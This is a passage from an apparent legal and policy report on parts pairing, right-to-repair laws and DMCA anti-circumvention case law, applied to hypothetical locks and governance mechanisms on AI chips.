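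Apple's case for parts pairing is strongest for face and fingerprint sensors. The sensor shares a secret key with the phone's security processor, so the processor can reject a counterfeit sensor that sends it a stolen fingerprint. But switching off the sensor is enough to protect the owner's data. In 2016 an Apple software update disabled entire iPhones, with the message "error 53", if someone outside Apple had replaced the fingerprint button. Apple apologised and released a fix that restored the phones but left fingerprint unlocking off.

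Pairing is harder to judge for batteries. A badly made battery can catch fire, and a buyer of a used phone would want to know if it has one. But a serial number identifies a battery's maker and is little guide to its condition. A worn Apple battery may be a worse choice than a new one from another reputable maker. This is a reason to tell the owner that the battery is unverified, but hardly a reason to disable functions.

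The repairers' case is strongest for screens, which store no secret data. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University showed in 2017 that a malicious replacement touchscreen could attack an Android phone, but pairing by serial number would not stop an attacker who could build such a screen, because shops can copy the number with a cheap device.

Apple also argues that pairing makes stolen phones less valuable for parts. This argument applies to every expensive component, but the maker can address the theft problem by refusing only parts from phones that their owners have reported lost or locked.

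### Trains that would not leave the workshop

In 2022 a Polish regional railway sent several trains made by Newag to an independent workshop, SPS, for major servicing. SPS followed the manual and reassembled the trains, but they would not move. SPS hired three researchers from the security group Dragon Sector, who extracted the software from the trains' computers and presented their findings at a hackers' congress in Hamburg in December 2023.

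The researchers reported code that disabled a train after it had stood for at least ten days at coordinates matching the workshops of SPS and other competitors of Newag. In some trains, replacing a component with one that had a different serial number also triggered a lock. An undocumented sequence of button presses in the driver's cab released the train. The software varied from train to train, but most of the roughly thirty they examined had some kind of lock.

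Newag denied putting such locks in its software, suggested that someone else had tampered with it, and sued both SPS and the researchers. The researchers said they had found locks in trains belonging to several operators, which makes tampering by a single workshop less likely. If their account is right, Newag's trains could detect where they were and act on it, a capability NVIDIA lacks for enforcing its data-centre clause. Apple tells the owner that it has not verified a part, whereas the trains appeared to be broken, which made the competitor look incompetent.

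### A tractor part that needs a dealer's laptop

The most important American case on repair locks is against Deere & Company, the maker of John Deere farm machinery. Small computers called electronic control units run many functions of a modern tractor, and a repairer often has to reprogram them after fitting a part. According to the *Amended Complaint* (2025) filed by the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, and five states, only Deere had the knowledge to build a tool that could do all of this reprogramming, and it gave the full version only to its authorised dealers. Farmers and independent shops could get a version that lacked key functions.

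A farmer might therefore have the right part and the skill to bolt it in, but still have to wait for a dealer in the middle of the harvest. Farmers couldn't easily switch brands to avoid this, because a large tractor or combine harvester costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and Deere estimates that a combine lasts 17 years on average. Kodak's customers had a similar problem with their copiers.

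Raza (2026) reported in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* that Deere called the lawsuit baseless and argued that it could not monopolise repair services it did not directly provide. The FTC argued that Deere profited through parts, since its dealers almost always fit Deere's own, more expensive ones. The complaint quotes a Deere employee who expected the weaker tool's price to put off nearly all customers, "but then we can't be accused of not making it available". It also quotes a dealer who called environmental compliance "the magic bullet to kill Right to Repair Legislation". The regulators picked these remarks to support their case, and no trial tested them.

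On 8 July 2026 Deere agreed to settle a lawsuit over repair restrictions and pay the states $1 million, without admitting or denying wrongdoing, according to Insurance Journal's *Deere Settles Lawsuit by FTC, States Over Equipment Repair Restrictions* (2026). The FTC announced that for ten years Deere must offer farmers and independent shops repair resources equivalent to those its dealers have. These explicitly include "pairing" newly installed electronic parts with the machine, so pairing remains, but dealers will no longer be the only ones who can do it.

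Much of the order is meant to close loopholes in that promise. Deere must share a new repair tool once more than half of its American dealer locations have it. Ferguson (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, justified this threshold as leaving room for pilot projects. Deere must also consider what farmers can afford when it sets prices, so that it can't make a tool available in name only. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit* adds that owners should be able to reprogram machines offline by 31 December 2026. Offline reprogramming helps on farms with poor internet connections and makes repairs less dependent on Deere's servers.

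The order takes legal effect only when a federal judge in Illinois signs it, and in late July the FTC still listed the case as pending. A separate class action by farmers ended in a proposed $99 million settlement, which received preliminary approval in May. *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that this would cover between 26% and 53% of the alleged overcharges, implying overcharges of roughly $190 million to $380 million. Individual farmers may get much less than those percentages suggest. Farm Action, which considers the deal inadequate, puts lawyers' fees and expenses at up to $51 million and the class at more than 200,000 members in *John Deere Settlement* (2026). At those figures, if everyone claimed, the average payment would be about $240 before administration costs.

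### What the laws forbid

The Deere order binds one company, but three states have general bans on parts pairing. Oregon passed the first in March 2024, and Colorado and Washington followed with similar wording. All three forbid manufacturers from using pairing to block a working replacement part, reduce a device's performance or display misleading warnings about parts. The table compares these laws with Texas's repair law and the EU's repair directive.

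| Law | Equipment covered | Rule on pairing | Main exceptions | Penalty or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | consumer electronics | banned in products made after 1 January 2025 | cars, medical devices, game consoles, energy storage | $1,000 a day from July 2027 |
| Colorado | most digital equipment, including business equipment | banned in products first made and sold or used there after 1 January 2026 | cars, most medical devices, game consoles; separate biometric parts | up to $20,000 per violation |
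| Washington | digital electronic products | banned, under a law in force since 1 January 2026 | cars, farm equipment, solar systems; separate biometric parts | attorney general only, under consumer protection law |
| Texas | digital electronic equipment | no specific ban; makers must supply parts and tools from 1 September 2026 | a long list of products; maker may refund or replace instead | attorney general only, after 30 days' notice |
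| EU directive | listed goods bought by consumers, such as phones and washing machines | banned unless legitimate and objective factors justify it | protection of intellectual property can be such a factor | set by each member state |

Many of the state details come from Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026), but its Oregon and Colorado entries need correcting. It lists phones among Oregon's exemptions, but the state exempted only phones sold before July 2021. It also gives a later starting date, July 2025. It says Colorado has no civil penalties, but a fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly (2024) treats a breach as a deceptive trade practice, which carries civil penalties.

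The biometric exception reflects the strongest part of Apple's argument. Washington limits it to stand-alone sensors that manufacturers don't bundle into commonly replaced parts. Without that condition, a manufacturer could build a fingerprint reader into every screen and keep pairing screens.

The rule against misleading warnings may be weaker than it seems. Apple's message that it cannot verify a screen is literally true, so a repairer would have to show that it still misleads people. Washington bans misleading alerts only if the owner can't dismiss them immediately. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Right to Repair Digital Electronic Equipment* (2024) still lets a maker use pairing to record and display a device's repair history.

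Texas's law is less direct. Its protection for trade secrets doesn't cover information needed for a repair, so a maker that pairs parts might have to supply the pairing tool. But the maker can also comply by giving the customer a refund or a replacement product, which leaves the lock in place.

EU member states had to apply the repair directive from 31 July 2026. It requires manufacturers of the listed goods to repair them for consumers on request, free or at a reasonable price. It also bars manufacturers from using contracts, hardware or software to impede repair, and from blocking independent repairers' use of second-hand or compatible parts that meet legal requirements. An exception for "legitimate and objective factors" leaves room for dispute, because a manufacturer will cite security for nearly any lock. The listed goods include servers, but the directive covers only goods bought by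 consumers, so it would not help a company that runs a data centre.

### Would Colorado's law cover an AI server?

Of the American repair laws, Colorado's is the best suited to a case about AI hardware. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1121* (2024) defines digital electronic equipment as any hardware product that depends on digital electronics to function, which plainly includes an AI server. iFixit, a repair company that campaigned for the law, wrote in *Colorado Adds Electronics to Right to Repair Protections* that it applies to servers in data centres.

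Opponents of that coverage read the law in much the same way and tried to change it. A bill introduced in February 2026 would have exempted information technology intended for critical infrastructure. Its official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Exempt Critical Infrastructure from Right to Repair* (2026), said the existing law "could include" such equipment. The bill's supporters argued that giving anyone repair tools and manuals for data-centre equipment would help attackers. Consumer Reports (2026) answered that the exemption was far too broad, partly because data centres and power plants buy many products that other customers also use. The state senate passed the bill on 16 April, but a House committee shelved it eleven days later, according to FastDemocracy's *Exempt Critical Infrastructure from Right to Repair* (2026).

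Suppose a company in Denver owns a server built in 2026 with eight GPUs. One fails, and the company buys a used replacement of the same model. If the server's firmware checks the new GPU's serial number and won't enable it without the server maker's approval, the maker is using parts pairing to prevent an owner from enabling a replacement part. This is the first practice the act forbids, and the official summary lists no exemption for AI servers or GPUs. The maker could probably keep the check if it gave owners a way to complete it themselves on fair terms, since the act also requires makers to supply the firmware and tools needed for repairs.

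The answer is less clear if the GPU itself needs an operating licence of the kind CNAS proposes. The licence would apply to all eight original GPUs as well as the replacement, so the manufacturer could argue that it has nothing to do with repair. The owner could reply that it has the same effect as parts pairing, because software identifies an individual component and keeps it from working until the maker approves. Proskauer's *Colorado Expands Right to Repair Law* gives the owner some support, since it describes the act as restricting "certain software authentication processes" that might frustrate independent repair. The manufacturer's reading seems stronger if the licence treats every chip alike, and the owner's seems stronger if the maker refuses to license second-hand chips.

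The act protects owners and independent repairers, so even after a clear breach, a company that rents GPUs from a cloud provider would have to rely on that provider to complain. TSS Colorado's *House votes to extend right-to-repair law to digital electronic equipment* reported that the bill exempted leased equipment at that stage. The final act does not require makers to supply tools that override privacy or anti-theft measures, and a vendor might describe a location check as an anti-theft measure. If Congress made operating licences compulsory, federal law would override any conflicting state rule.

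Some locks on server parts might escape the ban because of how they identify a part. AMD's Platform Secure Boot, a security feature of its server processors, lets a server maker burn its signing key into the processor's fuses. The processor then won't start with another maker's firmware, so a used chip from one brand of server may be useless in another. Colorado's definition of parts pairing refers to identifying components by a unique identifier, but this feature checks for a manufacturer's key. A buyer of used processors could therefore lose as much from this lock as from true pairing but have a weaker legal claim.

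### Did the laws change Apple's practice?

In April 2024, about two weeks after Oregon's governor signed the state's ban on parts pairing, Apple announced that it would accept used genuine parts in repairs of some iPhones. The change arrived that autumn with the iPhone 16 and iOS 18. A repairer can now fit a salvaged Apple screen and start calibration from the phone's settings, without first giving Apple a serial number to order the part. Apple extended this to used Face ID sensors on new models, and said it would let owners turn on True Tone with other companies' screens. The phone restricts calibration if the part came from a device whose owner had locked it or reported it lost.

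The timing suggests that the Oregon law mattered, but Apple said it had worked on reusing parts for two years, which would mean that it started well before the law passed. Oregon's ban didn't apply to the first iPhone 16s, which Apple made before January 2025, and fines can't have been the direct cause because they don't start until July 2027. Apple also faced pressure from elsewhere. The EU had adopted rules in 2023 that, from June 2025, require phone makers to give professional repairers the software tools that serial-numbered parts need. iFixit had embarrassed Apple in September 2023 by cutting the iPhone 14's repairability score from 7 to 4 out of 10 because of pairing. Apple probably acted because it expected several laws, including Oregon's.

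The new procedure is an improvement for repairers, but the phone still has to contact Apple to complete it. Apple now approves a wider range of parts and still decides which ones qualify.

Deere's experience suggests that access to repair tools alone may not change much quickly. In 2025, Deere began offering owners a more capable repair service, PRO Service. A year later the service had about a thousand daily users, according to a Wired report that Tsai quotes, while the FTC counted at least 1.8 million pieces of Deere farm equipment in the United States. Wired's reporter thought Deere was struggling to interest customers in the service or even make them aware of it. Use could also be low because of the price, because some functions were still missing, or because most machines don't need an electronic repair on a given day. The full set of tools was not due until the end of 2026, so the low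 number doesn't show that farmers never wanted them.

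## When does US anti-circumvention law protect a vendor's lock?

State repair laws can stop a manufacturer from blocking a replacement part, but they can't authorise anyone to break a lock that federal copyright law protects. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects technical locks, known legally as technological protection measures, that guard access to copyrighted works, including software. Circumvention means avoiding or disabling such a lock without the copyright owner's authority.

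American appeals courts disagree about whether a vendor can sue over circumvention that involves no illegal copying, so a company that unlocks a machine it owns may be liable in one part of the country but not in another.

### Three bans and their penalties

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* gives the text of section 1201, which contains three bans.

| Provision | What it forbids | Example |
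|---|---|---|
| 1201(a)(1) | circumventing a lock that controls access to a work | decrypting a device's firmware |
| 1201(a)(2) | making, selling or providing tools or services for doing so | selling a program that decrypts the firmware |
| 1201(b)(1) | making, selling or providing tools or services that defeat a lock on copying or another of the copyright owner's rights | selling a program that saves films from a service that only streams them |

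The two bans on tools apply if a product meets any one of three conditions: its maker designed it mainly for circumvention, it has little other commercial use, or its seller markets it for circumvention. The bans also cover services, so a repair shop that charges for unlocking machines risks liability.

The main exception for competitors concerns interoperability, the ability of programs to exchange information and use it. Someone with the right to use a program may circumvent a lock on it to learn what an independently created program needs to work with the locked one. They may also build and share tools for that purpose, as long as they don't infringe copyright or break another law.

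A vendor can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act, device or service without proving a loss. A company that sold 1,000 unlocking devices could owe between $200,000 and $2.5 million. A court can also ban further sales, order the destruction of the devices, and triple the damages if the company breaks the law again within three years. Criminal penalties apply only to people who break the law willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. They face up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offence, and both maximums double for a later one.

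### How a law about piracy reached printers

A lock on a machine's software can qualify for protection even if the vendor's only aim is to sell more toner. This is because copyright law treats a computer program as a literary work, and printers, tractors and GPUs all contain programs. Congress was worried about people copying films, music and software over the internet. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* describes the concern that copyright holders would use such locks to control durable goods and their aftermarkets.

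The printer maker Lexmark tried this in 2002 with discounted, single-use toner cartridges like those in the later *Impression Products* case. It put a chip in each cartridge, and the chip and the printer each calculated a code from data in the chip's memory. The printer would not work unless the codes matched. Static Control Components made a chip that passed this check and sold it to companies that refilled cartridges.

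A trial court temporarily banned Static Control's chips. On appeal, all three judges in *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc* (Sutton, Merritt and Feikens, 2004) agreed that Lexmark was unlikely to win under section 1201. Lexmark had argued that its check controlled access to the program that ran the printer, because the owner could not use the program without passing the check. Sutton, writing for the court, answered that buying the printer gave the owner access, because the program wasn't encrypted and anyone with the printer could read and copy it. He reasoned that a lock on a house's back door does not control access to the house if the front door has no lock.

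Sutton also distinguished the printer program from a film on a DVD. Playing a DVD shows the viewer the creative work that copyright protects, while running the printer program only moves paper and turns motors.

Static Control had also copied a Lexmark program that estimated how much toner was left. The program was 37 or 55 bytes long, depending on the printer. The printer checked it for errors before using it, and a replacement chip apparently needed the exact bytes to pass. The majority thought copyright probably did not protect the program when it served as a kind of password. It also thought Static Control could probably rely on the interoperability exception, because the chip also contained Static Control's own software.

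Under the court's reasoning about open access, a printer maker could get around the decision by encrypting its program. Merritt wrote separately that companies should not be able to create monopolies by "tweaking the facts of this case". He would have required the vendor to show that the other side circumvented the lock to pirate a work. Otherwise, he warned, car makers could put lock-out chips in their vehicles and control the whole market for replacement parts. The other judges did not join his opinion, though Feikens agreed that Congress had not meant the law to create such monopolies.

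Merritt also worried that the cost of litigation would let a large company wear down a smaller rival. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Static Control Components, Inc v. Lexmark Int'l, Inc* reports that Static Control redesigned its chips and sued for a ruling that they were legal, and that Lexmark replied with new copyright and patent claims. A jury found that Static Control had not induced patent infringement. In 2014, twelve years after Lexmark first sued, the companies were still in litigation, by then at the Supreme Court over false advertising.

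### A garage door and a link to copyright

Eight weeks before the Lexmark decision, another appeals court ruled in a dispute over garage door remotes. Chamberlain's Security+ openers used a rolling code, which changes the door-opening signal with each use so that a thief can't record and replay it. Skylink sold a universal remote, the Model 39, that could open these doors. According to Quimbee's *Chamberlain Group, Inc. v. Skylink Technologies, Inc*, the remote did not use the rolling code, but customers could synchronise it with Security+ openers. Chamberlain sued Skylink for selling a circumvention tool.

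Chamberlain lost because Skylink's remote enabled only uses that copyright law allows, according to the Federal Circuit's *The Chamberlain Group v. Skylink Techs* (2004). Buyers of a Chamberlain opener were entitled to use its software to open their own garages. The court held that the 1998 Act created new grounds for suing but no new property right. Patently-O's *Chamberlain Group v. Skylink Technologies* (2004) explains that a copyright owner therefore has to show a reasonable relationship between the circumvention and a right it already has under copyright law.

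The court's main argument was that if access alone were enough, any manufacturer could add a little copyrighted text or software to a product, encrypt it trivially, and gain a legal right to stop customers from using competing accessories.

Chamberlain had not explicitly limited which remotes its customers could use, according to LexPlug's *The Chamberlain Group, Inc. v. Skylink Technologies, Inc*. A GPU vendor with a restrictive driver licence would have a somewhat better argument that its customers lacked permission, but it would still have to connect the circumvention to copyright infringement.

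### The password on the maintenance code

Storage Technology made tape libraries, large machines in which a robot arm fetches data cartridges. When a library started, it loaded both the code that ran the machine and the maintenance code that diagnosed faults. The machine could not start without loading both, but the company licensed customers to use only the code that ran it. A password system called GetKey controlled the maintenance code's settings.

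Custom Hardware, an independent repair company, needed the fault codes that the maintenance software produced. It first built a device that guessed GetKey passwords, and later one that imitated a signal from the library's management computer so that the machine sent the codes after a restart. Storage Technology sued for copyright infringement, circumvention and theft of trade secrets, and a trial court ordered Custom Hardware to stop.

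In *Storage Technology Corporation v. Custom Hardware Engineering & Consulting, Inc* (2005), Judges Bryson and Rader disagreed about whether the repairs infringed copyright. Bryson, writing for the majority, lifted the order under section 117(c) of the Copyright Act, which lets a machine's owner, or someone the owner authorises, switch it on for maintenance even though doing so copies software into memory. Rader dissented because he agreed with Storage Technology that the maintenance code was not necessary to start the machine, so section 117(c) did not protect the repair company when it used that code.

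The majority then applied *Chamberlain*. The machine copied its software into memory every time it started, with or without Custom Hardware's device, so the device did not help anyone infringe copyright. It only let the repairer use functions that Storage Technology wanted to withhold. When the case returned to the trial court, Storage Technology lost for a different reason: the judge found that GetKey did not "effectively control access" to the system, The Register (2006) reported.

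The decision helps companies that repair AI servers, because section 117(c) plainly covers restarting a machine to find a fault. But the majority's reading of that section depended on the maintenance code being inseparable from the operating code. Bryson noted that the section would not cover access to a separate diagnostic program, so a vendor that keeps its diagnostics in one would be in a stronger position.

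### A game, a bot and a new right

The Ninth Circuit, which includes California and Washington, rejected *Chamberlain*'s approach in a case about World of Warcraft. MDY Industries sold Glider, a program that played the early levels of the game automatically. Blizzard, the game's maker, introduced Warden, software that checked for such programs before a player connected to its servers and during play. It disconnected anyone using one. MDY changed Glider to avoid detection and advertised the change.

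In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the appeals court found no copyright infringement but still held MDY liable for selling Glider, a tool that circumvented an access control. Judge Callahan wrote that Glider didn't copy Blizzard's game or help anyone avoid the subscription fee. MDY had sold 120,000 licences for $3.5 million, and the trial court had entered judgment against it for $6.5 million.

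Callahan based this on the wording of section 1201. The third ban refers to "a right of a copyright owner", but the two access bans refer only to a protected work. The statute lists decrypting a work as an example of circumvention, and someone who decrypts a film can watch it without infringing copyright. Congress also created exemptions only from the ban on circumventing access controls, which suggests it had created a new right there and wanted to limit it. Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Says DMCA Anticircumvention Provision Gives New Access Prevention Right* (2011) describes the result in its title.

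*MDY* fits the statute's wording better than *Chamberlain* does. If access were wrongful only when it led to infringement, the first two bans would add little to the third. But *Chamberlain* better fits the purpose of a copyright law, and it prevents a lock from giving a vendor power over accessories that copyright itself would not. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged the concern about competition and said it would consider antitrust law if a future case raised the issue.

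The court found that Warden protected only the live experience of the game, which players could reach only by connecting to Blizzard's servers. It did not protect the program files, or the separate images and sounds, because players already had these on their own computers. So even in the Ninth Circuit, a vendor has to identify a copyrighted work that its lock keeps people from reaching, much as in *Lexmark*.

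MDY raised the interoperability exception too late, so the court amended its opinion to say that it would not decide whether the exception covered Glider, according to Justia's *MDY Industries, LLC v. Blizzard Entertainment, Inc., et al*. A company that makes a compatible product can therefore still argue in California that the exception covers its product.

### Where each reading applies

The Federal Circuit, which decided *Chamberlain* and *Storage Technology*, mainly hears patent appeals. On copyright questions it follows the law of the region where the case began, as Bryson explained, so in a case from California it would have to follow *MDY*. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel all have their headquarters in California, and a vendor with a choice of court has a good reason to sue there.

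Two later disputes over equipment show how the difference can affect repairers. In 2010 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, considered a dispute between a maker of backup power supplies and a rival repair company. The maker's service software needed a dongle, a small device plugged into the computer, but the repair company's technicians had used a copy that someone else had modified to work without one. The court first followed *Chamberlain*, then withdrew that opinion and ruled more narrowly that the maker had not shown that the repair company itself had disabled the protection, and that using software someone else had unlocked was not circumvention.

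In 2019 Philips sued Summit Imaging, an independent company that services ultrasound machines, alleging that Summit used its own software to alter the machines' settings and switch on features that customers had not paid for. In 2020 a federal judge in Seattle let the circumvention claim proceed, following *MDY* in not requiring a link to copyright infringement. The judge was ruling early in the case on whether Philips had a valid claim, and did not decide whether Summit had done what Philips alleged. But the judge applied the reasoning of a video game case to paid features on a machine that a hospital owns, and Intel and NVIDIA have sold similar features.

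### When breaking a licence infringes copyright

*MDY* favours vendors on circumvention but limits their copyright claims over breaches of licence terms. Blizzard's terms banned bots, and it argued that a player who used one had no permission to load the game into memory, so each session made an infringing copy. Vendors prefer copyright claims to contract claims because copyright damages can reach $150,000 per work and the vendor can sue people it has no contract with.

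Callahan separated licence terms into conditions, which limit what the licence permits, and covenants, which are promises about behaviour. Breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract, while breaking a condition infringes copyright only if the user also does something that copyright law reserves to the owner, such as copying or adapting the work. Blizzard's ban on bots was a covenant, and using a bot did not involve any of those reserved acts. The court said that if it ruled otherwise, any software company could turn whatever conduct it disliked into infringement.

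In *Storage Technology*, Bryson gave the example of a licence that lets someone make one copy of a book but forbids them to read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe copyright, but reading the last ten pages would only breach the contract, because copyright doesn't give the author a right to control reading.

Under this rule, NVIDIA's ban on bypassing technical limits looks like a covenant. Delaware law governs NVIDIA's driver licence, as it did Blizzard's terms, and it treats an ambiguous term as a covenant where possible. NVIDIA's data-centre clause is harder to classify. Installing the driver on a server makes a copy, and NVIDIA could argue that it never licensed copies in data centres, as it argued against Sakura in 2017. The data centre's operator could reply that copyright covers making the copy, not the kind of building the computer is in.

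NVIDIA's licence also ends automatically when a user breaks any term. The company could then claim that every later use of the driver makes an unlicensed copy. If courts accepted this, a termination clause would turn every covenant into a condition, which is the result the court in *MDY* tried to prevent. A court that follows *MDY* would have good reason to reject the argument, but the opinion doesn't settle it.

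Failure to pay is a likely exception. In a footnote, the court said that a customer who keeps using software without making required payments "arguably may commit copyright infringement". NVIDIA's paid workstation and vGPU licences would fit this exception better than its data-centre clause. If NVIDIA could show that running the software without payment infringed its copyright, it might also establish the link that *Chamberlain* requires and win under either reading.

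### Exemptions for three years at a time

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from the ban on circumventing access controls, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Supporters of an exemption have to show that the ban is hurting, or is likely to hurt, people who want to use a kind of work without infringing copyright.

In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress renewed exemptions for repairing cars, farm machinery, medical equipment and devices designed mainly for consumers. New exemptions covered accessing vehicles' operational data and repairing retail-level commercial food-preparation equipment, such as the soft-serve ice cream machines in restaurants. iFixit and the consumer group Public Knowledge had asked for an exemption covering commercial and industrial equipment generally, with enterprise computing equipment among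 their examples, but the Librarian granted only the part about food equipment.

Researchers who test generative AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour were also refused an exemption in that round. The Copyright Office thought the obstacles they described, such as AI companies suspending their accounts, came mostly from the companies' terms of service and not from section 1201.

The consumer exemption probably covers repairs to NVIDIA's gaming cards but not to its data-centre GPUs, which NVIDIA doesn't design for consumers. It allows only diagnosis, maintenance and repair, so an owner may keep a device working to its original specifications or restore it to them. Removing a factory-set speed limit is an upgrade, which the exemption doesn't cover.

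These exemptions last until October 2027, when the next round's results are due. In the last round, the office took petitions in the summer of the year before its decision, and the first written evidence was due that December. On the same timetable, anyone seeking an exemption for AI servers would need to make the case in the winter of 2026–27.

Manufacturers can also challenge an exemption in court. Trade groups for medical device makers sued over the 2021 exemption for repairing medical equipment. In June 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that courts could review the Librarian's decision as they review other agency rules.

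An exemption that lets someone break a lock does not make it legal to sell a tool for breaking it. Under section 1201(a)(1)(E), an exemption is no defence to a claim under any other part of the law, including both bans on tools. For example, a farmer with an exemption to bypass a tractor's software lock for repairs may write and use a program that does this. An engineer who sells the same program to a thousand other farmers could owe up to $2.5 million in statutory damages, even though each of those farmers may lawfully break the lock. The exemption is therefore most useful to people who can do the work themselves, and few farmers can. A repair shop is in an awkward position because it may help an owner make an exempt repair, but the law also bans providing a circumvention service. State repair laws and the Deere settlement partly avoid this problem by making the manufacturer provide the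 tool.

### Three locks on an AI chip

Whether the law protects a lock on an AI chip would depend heavily on how the vendor built the lock. The table applies both readings to three hypothetical designs. It assumes that the customer owns the chip, lives in the United States and copies no software unlawfully.

| Lock | If *Chamberlain* applies | If *MDY* applies |
|---|---|---|
| Driver caps the chip's speed; driver code is readable | vendor probably loses | vendor probably loses |
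| Signed operating licence, needed to decrypt the chip's firmware | vendor probably loses while the owner has a right to run the firmware | vendor probably wins |
| Check that rejects an unapproved module; firmware is readable | vendor probably loses | vendor probably loses |
| The same check, but needed to decrypt the firmware | vendor probably loses | uncertain; depends largely on the interoperability exception |

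The speed cap is the vendor's weakest case because it guards no copyrighted work. The owner already has the driver and can read its code, and the cap only limits how fast a circuit runs. *Lexmark* and the part of *MDY* about files on players' own computers weigh against the vendor. Philips had a better argument because it alleged that Summit had unlocked features of Philips's software.

But removing the cap may involve ordinary copyright infringement. An edited driver may be an unauthorised adaptation, and giving it to others adds unauthorised distribution. The Copyright Act lets the owner of a copy adapt a program as an essential step in using it, but *MDY* held that players with restrictive licences did not own their copies. The court looked at whether the vendor called the deal a licence, significantly restricted transfer and imposed notable limits on use. NVIDIA's driver licence does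 all three. An owner is safer if the tool does not modify the driver. Some miners, for example, changed how their own program behaved instead.

The vendor has a much stronger case if an operating licence unlocks encrypted firmware. The owner can't read or run the firmware without the licence, so the licence controls access to a work, which the court found the lock in *Lexmark* did not do. Under *MDY*, the vendor would not need to show any copying. *Chamberlain* would help the owner, who has paid for the chip and may lawfully run its firmware, and so resembles the homeowner in that case opening their own garage. The vendor could try to avoid that result by making the right to use the firmware expire with the operating licence. Running the firmware afterwards would then arguably be unlicensed copying, particularly if the customer had stopped paying.

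An operating licence built wholly into the hardware may be more secure than one enforced in software, but section 1201 might not protect it at all. If a circuit stops the chip's clock when the licence expires, a person who physically disables that circuit has not necessarily gained access to any program.

The module check most closely resembles the toner chip and the garage remote. Suppose a server rejects network modules that the vendor has not approved, and a rival sells one that passes the check. If the server's firmware is readable, the rival has a good defence under *Lexmark*. If passing the check also decrypts the firmware, a vendor in California could argue that the rival's module is a tool for accessing a copyrighted work. The rival could answer that the interoperability exception applies because its own software must pass the check to work with the server. *Lexmark* supports that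 defence, and the Ninth Circuit has left it open.

Before a court rules on this dispute, the lock's cryptography may already determine whether the rival can make a compatible module. Lexmark's check used a public method that Static Control could reproduce. If a module instead has to sign a message with a private key that only approved suppliers have, the rival can't imitate it and may have to alter the server's firmware, which would make an infringement claim more likely under either reading.

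### Does a public purpose matter?

Section 1201 does not distinguish a lock that enforces export controls from one that protects a vendor's prices. Bypassing a lock counts as circumvention if the copyright owner did not permit it, and the vendor usually owns the copyright in an AI chip's firmware. If an operating licence served both purposes, under *MDY* the vendor would have the same claim against a smuggler as against a customer avoiding a fee. Under *Chamberlain* the vendor would probably have no claim against either unless they infringed its copyright, even if Congress had required the lock that the smuggler defeated.

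A government that relied on section 1201 to protect a public lock would also depend on the vendor. Bypassing a lock with the copyright owner's permission isn't circumvention, so a vendor could authorise a favoured customer to do it without breaking this law. Both could still face penalties under export control law.

Section 1201(e) exempts authorised investigations, intelligence work and information security by federal, state and local officials and their contractors. A government inspector could therefore break into an AI chip's firmware to learn whether its location check also enforced the vendor's prices. A customer with the same suspicion would need to fit a narrower exception, such as the one for security testing. That exception covers good-faith work on a security flaw with permission from the computer's owner or operator, and a hidden commercial restriction may not count as a security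 flaw.

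## Which chip governance designs could also enforce commercial terms?

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), who propose chip governance features in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that such features could also help chip companies enforce their own terms of service. They give the example of customers who have breached NVIDIA's terms by buying gaming GPUs in large numbers and connecting them to train AI models, because this may cost less than buying data-centre GPUs or because it avoids export-controlled products. They argue that monitoring such activity could let chip companies segment the market and restrict products to their intended uses, so the companies may gain from adopting the features.

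This is weak evidence of what chip companies want, since the ten authors come from universities, non-profits and the think tank RAND. They also name another incentive, that regulators who could monitor exported chips might allow sales to more countries. But the example shows that the same feature can serve both public and commercial purposes. Detecting gaming cards in an AI cluster would help a government find companies avoiding export controls and help NVIDIA find companies avoiding its data-centre prices.

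### Operating licences

The public purpose of an operating licence is to make a smuggled or stolen chip nearly worthless. O'Gara and colleagues describe a system that combines a licence, a meter and a way to slow the chip.

The chip holds the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can alter. The issuer signs a licence for a fixed amount of work, and, as with Intel On Demand, each licence works on only one chip. Each new licence has a higher serial number, and the chip rejects older licences, so the owner can't use the same one twice. A meter counts down the permitted work, and when none is left, the chip stops or slows down.

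Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that RAND's 2024 version would leave an unlicensed GPU with 1% of its performance. Ansari compares this to Intel On Demand and calls Intel's scheme commercially viable, but Tom's Hardware had already reported that Intel was quietly discontinuing it.

A vendor could use the same steps to collect rent. It could sell a chip cheaply, then sign a new one-month licence only after each payment. If a customer stopped paying, the vendor wouldn't have to repossess the chips, because they would soon be of little use to anyone.

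Blocking resale would take more information, since the licence is tied to a chip and not to its owner. The issuer would have to learn that a chip had been sold before it could refuse to license the new owner. CNAS says that on-chip mechanisms would need a supporting system that tracks who owns data-centre AI chips. Regulators would want such a register to find diverted chips, and a vendor with access could also use it to find second-hand ones.

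The choice of meter affects what a vendor could charge for. Counting clock cycles, the basic steps of a chip's operation, barely distinguishes between kinds of work, while counting the data sent between chips mainly picks out models too large for one chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that metering several quantities could make tampering harder and help regulators adapt if AI development changes. Such metering would also let a vendor charge more for large-scale training than for work on a single chip. Much of the measuring equipment already exists. Ansari notes that NVIDIA's H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory access, power use and traffic between GPUs.

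### An off-switch in thousands of pieces

If a chip relies on a single licence check, an attacker who defeats that check can unlock the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the check across thousands of small circuits called security blocks.

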